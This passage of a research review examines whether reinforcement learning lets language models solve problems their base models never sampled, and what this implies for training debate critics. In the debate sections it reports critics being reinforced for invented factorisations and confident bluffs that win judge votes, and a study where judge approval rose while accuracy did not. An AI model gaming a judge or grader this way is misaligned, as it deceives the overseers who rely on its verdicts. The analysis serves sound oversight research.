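|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 100%, 100% (8,192 attempts) |
| Colouring a graph with 20 vertices | 0%, 88.1% | 90.1%, 100% (4,096 attempts) |
| Planning how to move boxes | 2.4%, 9.7% | 34.5%, 49.2% (16,384 attempts) |
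| Family relationships | 14%, 84% | 100%, 88% (1,024 attempts) |

The base model solved all of the dice problems with 8,192 attempts per question but none with four, so a small test would have made the trained model's skill look completely new. On the graph puzzles, the base model's score was still rising steeply at the largest number of attempts, so more attempts might close the remaining gap. The box-moving puzzles are better evidence that training produced new solutions, because the base model improved by less than four points between 4,096 and 16,384 attempts and stayed about 14 points behind the trained model. But Wu and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have learned to combine skills it already had, or to write complete answers more reliably in the required format.

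Longer training can also undo earlier gains. Wu and colleagues followed a separate 1.5B run in which the model had gained 13 olympiad questions and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Chen, Zheng and colleagues had found a similar decline after early gains in their 7B runs. More training on the same problems therefore doesn't reliably extend what a model can solve, though neither experiment used the full set of measures in *Scaling Up RL*.

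Those measures were meant to preserve variety. Token-level entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain about its next token, did rise from 0.44 to 0.52 on average across five mathematics tests. But the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model gave a narrower range of answers. A debate critic could likewise vary its wording and intermediate steps while making the same few objections.

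### Lucky answers in large samples

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Models do not guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary widely is more likely to reach the right answer by luck when it gets many attempts. Training that makes answers more consistent can therefore remove lucky successes without removing any ability.

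Guessing is especially likely to succeed on the puzzles about family relationships, because the answer is a word such as "uncle" or "grandmother". A model that tried every common relationship would eventually solve every question. The trained model's apparent loss, from 100% to 88%, may therefore reflect less guessing.

Guessing explains the programming results less well, because a solution has to pass a set of tests. Across the three programming benchmarks, version 1 of the Nemotron model gained 16 problems and lost 37. That difference is too large to confidently attribute to chance, so at least some of the losses probably involved real solutions.

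### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. An attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before its answer, are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only these successes.

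Wen and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8B reasoning model graded each solution three times, looking for missing steps and mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts. They calculated results under three rules, which required the reasoning to pass at least one, most or all of the three checks.

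On final answers alone, the base model caught up as k increased, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues repeated the grading with larger models and found the same pattern. These are the results from gpt-oss-120b, the largest grader, with 1,024 attempts per problem and approval from most of its three checks:

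| Test (30 problems each) | Correct answer at least once: base, trained | Correct reasoning at least once: base, trained |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26, 27 | 15, 23 |
| AIME 2025 | 23, 26 | 9, 23 |

The trained model gained eight problems and lost four when graded on final answers, but gained 22 and lost none when only solutions with approved reasoning counted. On 13 of those 22, the grader approved at least 21 of the trained model's solutions, so an occasional grading error is unlikely to explain those gains.

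On one AIME 2025 problem, the base model gave the right answer 160 times, but the grader approved none of its reasoning. The trained model was right 154 times, and the grader approved 136 of those solutions. This improvement doesn't show up in a comparison of final answers. Random guessing would produce about one correct answer, so the base model must have had some fairly consistent route to the answer, possibly an unsound shortcut or an argument with missing steps.

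Despite these gains, the base model might still be able to produce the reasoning. It had no approved solutions in 1,024 attempts, but its true rate could be as high as 0.29%. On the problem with the largest increase, the trained model had 978 approved solutions out of 1,024 (95.5%), which is at least 327 times that upper limit.

The smaller gains depend heavily on the grader. On one AIME 2024 problem, the trained model gave 483 correct answers, and the grader approved the reasoning behind only one. If the grader mistakenly approved one flawed solution in 500, the chance of at least one such mistake among 483 solutions would be about 62%. Checking each solution three times does little to prevent this if the grader overlooks the same flaw every time.

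The grading may also be biased in favour of the trained model. Wen and colleagues found that the graders agreed less about its solutions than about the base model's, probably because its mistakes were subtler. They acknowledge that training may have taught the model to write reasoning in which the grader cannot find an error. They checked some of the rejected solutions by hand, but the examples they print are all from the base model. Checking a random sample of the trained model's approved solutions would test this better.

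The advantage did not appear on every test. On easier mathematics problems, the base model also found correct reasoning with enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. More importantly, the gap at large k disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with its base model, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. They suggest that this earlier training had taught most of what answer-based rewards could add. Their result is therefore compatible with the findings of Wu and colleagues, who mostly used base models trained in this way.

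The two papers disagree more directly about programming. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron 7B kept a lead over its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues gave the same models 2,048 attempts and found that, compared with the base model, the trained model gained five problems and lost six on version 5, and gained one and lost two on version 6. The lead may disappear with more attempts, or the two groups' sampling settings may have affected the result.

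### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically how rewarding only answers could improve reasoning. Suppose that a share p of the model's responses contain correct reasoning. Those responses reach the right answer with probability α, and responses with flawed reasoning reach it with probability β. In a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantages are

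correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often, α is greater than β and training favours it. With p = 10%, α = 90% and β = 10%, correct reasoning has an average advantage of about 1.87, and flawed reasoning about −0.21. If flawed reasoning reached the right answer 80% of the time, the advantage of correct reasoning would fall to about 0.23.

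This argument explains how correct reasoning becomes more common once the model samples it. The theorem is therefore consistent with the reweighting view, even though Wen and colleagues present their experiments as evidence against that view.

Flawed reasoning can also survive training because it still earns rewards. By the end of a similar run by Wen and colleagues, the model answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time, but on a typical one of these problems, only about 70% of the correct answers had correct reasoning. Once every rollout in a group has the right answer, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favor those with sound reasoning.

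DAPO-Qwen-32B showed the same weakness on some test problems. On one from AIME 2024, training raised the number of correct answers from 194 to 666 out of 1,024, while the number with approved reasoning went from 23 to 22. On another, the number of correct answers barely changed, from 266 to 263, but the number with approved reasoning fell from 175 to 84.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

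One of the base model's solutions reaches the correct answer through an unsound argument. The problem is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus centred at the origin with all four corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1, where BD is a diagonal. The model wrongly treats the rhombus as a square, then uses the wrong coordinates for a corner. A correct calculation for a square would give 960, but the second mistake happens to halve this to 480, the correct answer to the original problem.

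Suppose a proposer in a debate makes only the first mistake and answers 960. A critic might reply, "This is wrong, because the diagonals of a rhombus need not be perpendicular." The verdict is right but the reason is false, since those diagonals are always perpendicular. A valid refutation could give a rhombus with corners at (√80, √72), (−√270, √300) and the points opposite them. The judge can confirm that all four corners lie on the hyperbola and that the diagonals are perpendicular. One diagonal has a squared length of 4 × (80 + 72) = 608, so 960 cannot be the answer.

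Rewarding the critic only for its verdict would not teach it to prefer the second reply. When the claim is false, every critique that ends in "wrong" earns the reward, whatever reason it gives. In the notation above, α and β are both 1, so all the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. Adding true claims to the training set would help only if better reasons led the critic to better verdicts.

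Grading only verdicts can also hide a new refutation. If the base model already says "wrong" about every false claim, its score on those claims cannot rise, even if training teaches it to find counterexamples. The stricter measure in mathematics therefore supports testing critics on their reasons, as long as the grader can reliably tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

### A famous conjecture refuted by a frontier system

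The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and frontier systems can now find much harder refutations. In November 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a leading open problem in optimisation. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains its history. Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions are connected by a path of at most n − d edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but a weaker version, in which the number of edges is bounded by a fixed polynomial in n and d, remained open. Experts disagreed about whether it was true. The OpenAI model proved that the necessary number of edges can grow faster than any polynomial. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes the result as one of many major AI-driven advances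 across mathematics.

The proof passed a check in Lean, so its reasoning is sound as well as its verdict. It shows that an AI system can refute a claim that specialists had been unable to settle for years, but not what reinforcement learning contributed. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of earlier results from the same repository, attributes those results to an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human guidance. The decisive idea could have come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, a very large search or some combination. To separate them, OpenAI would have to give the model's earlier version the same instructions, tools and amount of computing, and see whether it ever finds the same refutation.

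## Learning tasks that start with no observed success

Smaller experiments can directly compare what a model solves before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers invent a task that the model cannot have seen in pretraining, choose which skills to teach it first, and measure its success rate before reinforcement learning begins. In several of these experiments, the trained model reliably solved problems that its base model had failed in every recorded attempt. But the base model usually had some successes on the training problems, or the researchers gave it extra help, such as partial credit or worked examples.

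### Combining functions a model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One function removes repeated adjacent letters and another removes vowels. Applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "ths".

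Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. The researchers showed it the function's code, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of them with the code removed, so that it had to remember what each function name meant. This fine-tuned model was the base model for reinforcement learning, which gave a reward of 1 for the right final string and 0 otherwise. They trained the model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others, so memorising particular pairs could not help.

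Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two-function problems and near zero on longer ones. Training on two-function problems raised accuracy on longer problems that did not appear in training, from about 5% to 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four. The base model did not catch up on the harder problems when given more attempts. On five-function problems, a model trained on one- and two-function problems led it by 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 with 1,024.

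The base model could already solve many two-function training problems when it had enough attempts, and the algorithm discarded any problem on which all 16 rollouts failed. The model therefore learned to combine functions on problems where it could already earn rewards, then applied the same procedure to longer problems. The four-step calculation predicted this effect for a critic that practises on easier claims.

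The fine-tuning may have made the base model look weaker than Llama was. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify answers to three-function problems, and more than half of the base model's answers ignored how the functions were combined, for example by analysing only one function. Fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function examples could easily have caused this. Llama's pretraining data must also have included many nested function calls, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. After training on two-function problems, the model no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying individual functions.

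The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning, but its reinforcement learning used only the string functions. Practice at combining functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while practice on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

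### Learning from failures as well as successes

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model over several rounds on its own correct answers to two-function problems. The fine-tuned model scored only 15% on new two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 64% and 27%. Both methods started from the same base model and used the same kind of problem, so the difference must come from how they used the model's attempts.

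*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers an explanation based on a task in which the researchers could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings according to fixed rules. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. At the lowest of five difficulty levels, a step-by-step solution fits within the limit. Each higher level needs one more step than the last, so the model can stay within the limit only by taking shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

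The base model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. It failed all 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there was below about 0.01%, with 95% confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The training problems came only from levels 1 to 3, where the base model sometimes succeeded, so this experiment also depended on rewards from easier problems.

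Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. The fine-tuned model also took many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid step could still count as a success. Fine-tuning then trained the model to copy the whole solution, including that step.

GRPO also uses the failures. For any feature of a response, such as a particular shortcut, Abdulsalam and colleagues show that the direction of the update depends on

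(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. The step's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Fine-tuning on the two successes would teach the model to repeat the step. The formula ignores the KL penalty and some details of the algorithm, but it fits what the researchers observed. Invalid shortcuts stayed rare under reinforcement learning, while valid ones became more common than ordinary steps after about 12,500 iterations.

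Whether the model learned shortcuts depended on its pretraining data. In some versions of the data, steps that shorten the string tended to follow one another, while in others they were scattered among steps that lengthen it. Models that had seen long runs of shortening steps later learned many valid shortcuts, but a model that had seen about as many such steps in shorter runs learned far fewer. The model therefore needed experience using the rules in sequence as well as knowledge of each rule.

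Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. They gave the logic gates meaningless names and fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. For example, B XOR B is always 0 and A XOR 0 is A, so A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A in two steps. Doing both steps at once saves tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit the limit, but it rarely solved circuits whose step-by-step solution was too long, even with 1,024 attempts.

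Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer. Within 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty beyond the limit. Every solution used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps. The two shortcuts that training required worked on all 42 test circuits where they applied, each with new variable names. The model also learned a closely related shortcut that no training problem required, X OR (Y XOR Y) = X, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits. But it did not use (X AND Y) OR X = X, a different kind of simplification, on any of the 11 circuits where that would have worked.

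The base model rarely solved the longer circuits, largely because of the token limit. It could already remove gates one at a time, so with more space it would probably have solved many of them. Reinforcement learning taught it a shorter method. Training could similarly help a critic with a strict word limit, but that differs from teaching it to find errors it would miss even with unlimited space.

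### Partial credit for programs that never pass

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of training on problems with no observed success. It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The paper introduces a new text language for the factories and new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

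Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are still compatible with a success rate of 2.3%. If the model failed every attempt on all 100 puzzles in the test set, its average success rate was probably below about 0.023%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only programs passing every test made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward distinguishes better failures from worse ones, though it does not show the model a correct program. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with less than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. Partial credit may have stopped helping because a program can earn it without coming close to a solution. For example, a factory that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct.

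After this warm-up, the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for when a network suddenly generalises after long training with little visible progress.

The model may have had some successes to learn from during the long plateau. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 puzzles, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 rollouts. Even at a constant success rate of 0.01%, about 35 of them would have passed every test. The calculation for a rare refutation also predicts a flat curve followed by a fairly sudden rise. Partial credit probably made complete solutions just common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce.

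This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can go well beyond what the base model samples in practice, without a teacher's solutions. But the researchers needed tests that gave useful information about failed programs, and even those didn't always help. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two kinds of reward. One task was a single AIME problem, which was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in about 4% of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10%, while partial credit for reaching any of five parts of the known solution raised it to 92%.

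Clay and colleagues conclude that partial credit can teach behaviour the base model has almost no chance of producing, but their successful examples started from higher rates than that description suggests. In one, the starting success rate was 4%, at which about 27% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer. In the other, a 1.7B model had to produce a particular film quotation. It did so in about 0.5% of attempts before training, and partial credit for similar text raised this to nearly 50%.

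They also tested a version of the 7B model that they had trained to avoid the correct AIME answer. It gave that answer in none of 128 attempts before reinforcement learning and none afterwards, even though training rewarded partial solutions. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it learned parts of the solution.

Partial credit was not always necessary. Another model was rewarded only for complete success, and its rate of producing the film quotation rose from 3.5% to 99.9%. The same starting rate can evidently be enough on one task and too low on another.

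Giving a debate critic partial credit would require a judge or checker that can recognise progress towards a refutation. Someone who already knows the refutation could list its parts, as Clay and colleagues did for the AIME solution. Without such a list, the critic might learn to earn partial credit without finding a refutation. In the counterexample experiments by Zouak and colleagues, partial credit made the model worse at recognising true theorems. Sun and colleagues used partial credit only for the warm-up, so the model could not keep earning rewards for incomplete programs.

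### Amplification, missing composition and missing skills

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do, and proposes measuring two things before training. The first is effective support, which Qu estimates by checking whether the model produces a complete solution within the largest practical number of attempts. The second is how well the model performs each step when told exactly what to do. Qu uses the lowest score among the steps, since one unreliable step can ruin the solution. A model that performs three necessary steps correctly 95%, 90% and 20% of the time scores 20%.

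Together, the measurements distinguish three situations:

- **Amplification:** the model performs the steps reliably and sometimes produces complete solutions, so reinforcement learning can make those solutions more frequent.
- **Missing composition:** the model performs every step when asked but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning may help if it finds an occasional success, but otherwise the model needs easier problems, examples or partial credit.
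- **Missing skills:** the model cannot perform at least one of the steps and probably needs other training first.

A model might also solve the whole problem but fail tests of the individual steps. Qu then recommends reading the model's solutions, because the model may be using a different method or the tests may be faulty.

Qu tested these ideas with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem required two to four steps and used both operations. A response received the reward only if every intermediate string and the final string were correct.

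Three small models received different amounts of fine-tuning before 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 150 test problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving digits, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
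| Moving digits, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both operations, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models that had learned both operations separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but none combined them successfully in 9,600 attempts at the test problems. Two of the three still scored zero after reinforcement learning.

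Gemma was the exception, probably because it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning. If it solved each of those six only once in 64 attempts, its overall success rate was about 1 in 21,000. Qu found these successes only after seeing the unexpected result, and reports no similar check for the two Qwen models. The explanation is plausible, but it would be stronger if the Qwen models had produced no successes in the same number of attempts.

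After reinforcement learning, Gemma's pass@64 was only 50.0%, barely above its pass@1, so it solved some problems almost every time and the rest almost never.

A hundred mixed examples from outside the models' own attempts were enough to start the Qwen models learning. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, so the model could solve within 64 attempts many test problems that it had previously failed 64 times.

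The results support measuring complete solutions more than measuring individual skills. After learning only to move digits and then seeing 300 mixed examples, the models still failed almost every time when asked just to add 3 to the first digit, so by Qu's measure they lacked a necessary skill. But they sometimes added 3 correctly as part of a longer problem, and reinforcement learning improved them considerably. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing individual skills improves predictions once effective support is known.

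*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that prior skills matter. Its questions about invented people required combining facts from earlier training with facts in the prompt. A 1.5B model that had learned to use each source separately answered between 24% and 35% of these combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar they were. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled its accuracy. Other copies of the model reached similar starting scores after training on a small sample of combined questions, but the same reinforcement learning hardly improved them.

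Starting accuracy alone therefore did not predict how much a model would learn. The model with both skills also kept its lead over its base model at 512 attempts. But at least 24% of its answers were correct at the start, so training had many successes to reinforce. The experiment shows that prior skills can help a model learn more from its early successes, but it does not show that a model with those skills can learn without any.

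The distinction between a model that cannot yet combine skills and one that never succeeds may also explain why the results of *Select and Improve* (2026) differ from those of Yuan and colleagues. That paper reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it could solve the individual problems. Yuan and colleagues used no such examples, but their model trained on two-function problems that it could sometimes solve, whereas a model that starts with chains of three to five problems may never earn a reward.

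Training on separate skills has produced mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved on individual mathematical skills but usually failed on problems that required two of them together. Sun and colleagues found much better transfer in programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate features, such as moving containers and gravity, their model passed 60–70% of tests on several new combinations, up from almost none. They suggest that a programmer can join two parts of a simulation fairly directly, while a mathematical problem may require a new idea to connect the skills. Their model still failed almost completely on simulations that required a different approach, such as those with perfectly repeating motion.

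### Using easier problems to reach harder ones

Easier problems can give a model its first rewards, but only if they teach something the harder problem needs. Sun and colleagues tried this as an alternative to partial credit. After training on basic Manufactoria puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the number with a threshold. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. When both copies moved on to the puzzles that the original model had never solved, the copy that had practised patterns mastered nearly all of them, while the other made little progress.

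The target puzzles also involved finding patterns, which probably explains the difference. This suggests that easy false claims will help a debate critic most when refuting them takes some of the same reasoning as refuting hard ones, so ordering claims from easy to hard may not be enough.

A stronger teacher can help when no suitable easier problems exist. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes three rounds of training on mathematics. In each round, the model received worked solutions to about 20 problems and then underwent reinforcement learning. It could solve half of these problems only with many attempts, and had failed the other half in all 256 attempts. Across five base models and three tests, the base models failed a problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After training, the models solved 226 of these.

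The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, from 538 to 350, because the models also stopped solving 38 problems they had previously solved. Chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions. One base model's starting score may also understate its ability. It answered only 15.2% of MATH500 problems correctly on the first attempt, even though it had already learned from a strong reasoning model. A short response limit or trouble with the answer format may have lowered the score.

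Even so, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. As with distillation, though, some of the ideas came from the teacher.

### Finding where a solution breaks down

A success rate of zero doesn't show which part of a problem is difficult for a model. Qu proposes locating the difficulty with a "handoff curve", H(t), which measures how often the model completes a correct solution when given its first t steps. H(0) is the success rate without help.

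Suppose a problem needs four steps, and a model produces these results:

| Steps supplied | Attempts that reach the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 95% |

The jump from 1% to 80% suggests that the model has trouble with the second step. It can usually finish once it has that step, so more practice on the last two steps would help little. Researchers could then check whether the model can perform the second step when told to. If it can, its difficulty is choosing that step at the right moment; otherwise, it lacks the skill to perform it.

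Qu's experiments did not measure handoff curves, so they do not show how well the curves predict the results of training. The curves also depend on the solution chosen. A model might do badly when continuing an unfamiliar argument but succeed with a different one of its own, so researchers should try several correct solutions where they exist.

The same method could help diagnose why a debate critic never refutes a certain false claim. Researchers could tell the critic which assumption is missing and see whether it can construct a counterexample. If it usually can, training should focus on noticing missing assumptions. If it still fails, rewarding complete refutations will probably achieve little until the critic can construct that kind of counterexample. Success with the hint does not show that the critic could refute the claim in a real debate, because the hint also reveals that the claim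 is false.

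## How learning from a debate differs from learning from checked answers

In RLVR, a group of rollouts that all fail leaves the model unchanged. In debate, training still changes a critic that finds no refutation, because the judge's votes differ from one critique to the next. The critic also has to find one error in someone else's answer instead of solving the problem, and its opponent is learning too. These differences could help a critic reach refutations its base model never sampled, but they could also lead training away from them.

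### What the judge rewards when no critique refutes the claim

In the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, training sampled several critiques of the same solution, and the reward for each was the share of eight judge votes that went against the proposer. Suppose the proposer claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n, and the critic writes eight critiques, none of which is a refutation. The table applies GRPO's formula to an invented set of votes. (Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm.)

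| Critique | Votes against the proposer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "n = 20 gives 461, which is 7 × 67" (false) | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | +2 |
| "The proposer tested only forty values" (true, but no proof that the claim is false) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1 |
| Three vague complaints about rigour | 1 of 8 each | 0.125 | 0 |
| Three bare verdicts of "wrong" | 0 of 8 each | 0 | −1 |

A perfect checker would have given all eight critiques a reward of 0, so GRPO would have made no update. Here, the update most strongly reinforces an invented factorisation, which is wrong because 7 × 67 is 469. The critic will now invent factorisations more often, even though it lost the majority vote every time.

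GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn a very small difference in reward into a large advantage. If one critique wins a single vote and the other seven win none, its advantage is about 2.65, the same as a lone valid refutation would get under a perfect checker. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells et al., 2026) describes training debaters on competition mathematics in groups of eight, with advantages computed by subtracting only the group mean. Under that rule, the single vote would give an advantage of about 0.11, compared with 0.875 for a critique that won all eight votes while the others won none. But each critique in a group answered a different proposal for the same problem, so a critic could also gain an advantage by drawing a weaker proposal by chance.

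Some of the variation in votes is chance. If the judge voted against the proposer 10% of the time regardless of what the critique said, more than 99% of groups would have unequal rewards. Over many groups these chance differences mostly cancel out, and the critic learns whatever reliably wins votes, which might be a confident tone or a precise-looking number.

A model trained to convince a judge can earn more reward without becoming more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on GSM8K word problems against a judge that had no reference answers. The share of solutions the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the models' true accuracy stayed at 20%. The same could happen to critics, since they also earn reward by convincing a judge. The size of the gap may differ, though, because Zhou's models wrote solutions and had their reasoning suppressed.

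A refutation changes the calculation if the judge recognises it. If "n = 40 gives 41 × 41" replaced one of the bare verdicts in the table and won all eight votes, its advantage would be about 2.45, and the advantage of the false factorisation would fall from 2 to 0.41. However, a very rare refutation will be missing from almost every group, and those groups will continue to reward persuasion. If the critic meanwhile learns bluffs that win all eight votes, a refutation that appears later cannot get a higher reward than the bluffs.

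The votes could also work as partial credit. "Look for a value of n that shares a factor with 41" is not yet a refutation, but four votes from the judge would move the critic towards one, much as partial credit started the learning on the factory puzzles. This requires the judge to rank critiques by how close they come to a refutation, without having that refutation. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expected debates between more capable models to produce more accurate judgements as long as the models' ability to refute grew with their general skill in argument. In the table, the reward improves the critic's skill in argument but not its ability to refute.

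### When one error is enough

A critic has an advantage over a proposer because it needs to find only one wrong step in an argument that the proposer has to get entirely right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. The critic, which doesn't have to write a correct program itself, claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function through that input, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the system runs a different version of the library. A judge can settle the debate by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

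A single error is less decisive when the debate is about a final answer. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the proposer's answer was correct, and an answer can be correct despite a bad step, as in the solution whose two faulty sums cancelled out. Once the critic has shown that the reasoning is unreliable, the judge may have to derive the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming one mistake. A critic can also lose votes despite finding a real error. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, critics without room for private reasoning often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a genuine one, which made the judge suspicious of the genuine one too.

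The critic may also be unable to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a proposer that claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The rules require the critic to pick an interval where this is false, and the proposer then divides that interval again. Both debaters can quickly learn that the number has factors by running the Miller–Rabin test, but no efficient way to find them is publicly known. If only one interval in ten contains a factor, a critic that guesses will choose correctly six times in a row about once in a million debates. More practice on such numbers would not help unless the critic discovered a new method of factoring.

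This is an example of an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know a flaw exists but neither can locate it. The difficulty comes partly from the rules, since a judge who could check the Miller–Rabin calculation would have a refutation of the original claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, under which the critic gives each part of the proposer's argument a probability of being true. The proposer then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one part in ten is false and neither side can tell which, the critic can give every part a 90% chance of being true. The proposer cannot point to a large error in those probabilities and so gains little, which means the critic can do well without finding the flaw.

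These rules also reject true claims if every argument the proposer can find for them would fail if those probabilities changed slightly. The main theorem proves that a good critic exists, using not much more computation than the proposer, but it doesn't give a practical way to train one. The proof builds this critic through repeated corrections that require the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run that procedure. Under their rules, training therefore has to find well-judged probabilities instead of a missing refutation.

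### Building a refutation from familiar skills

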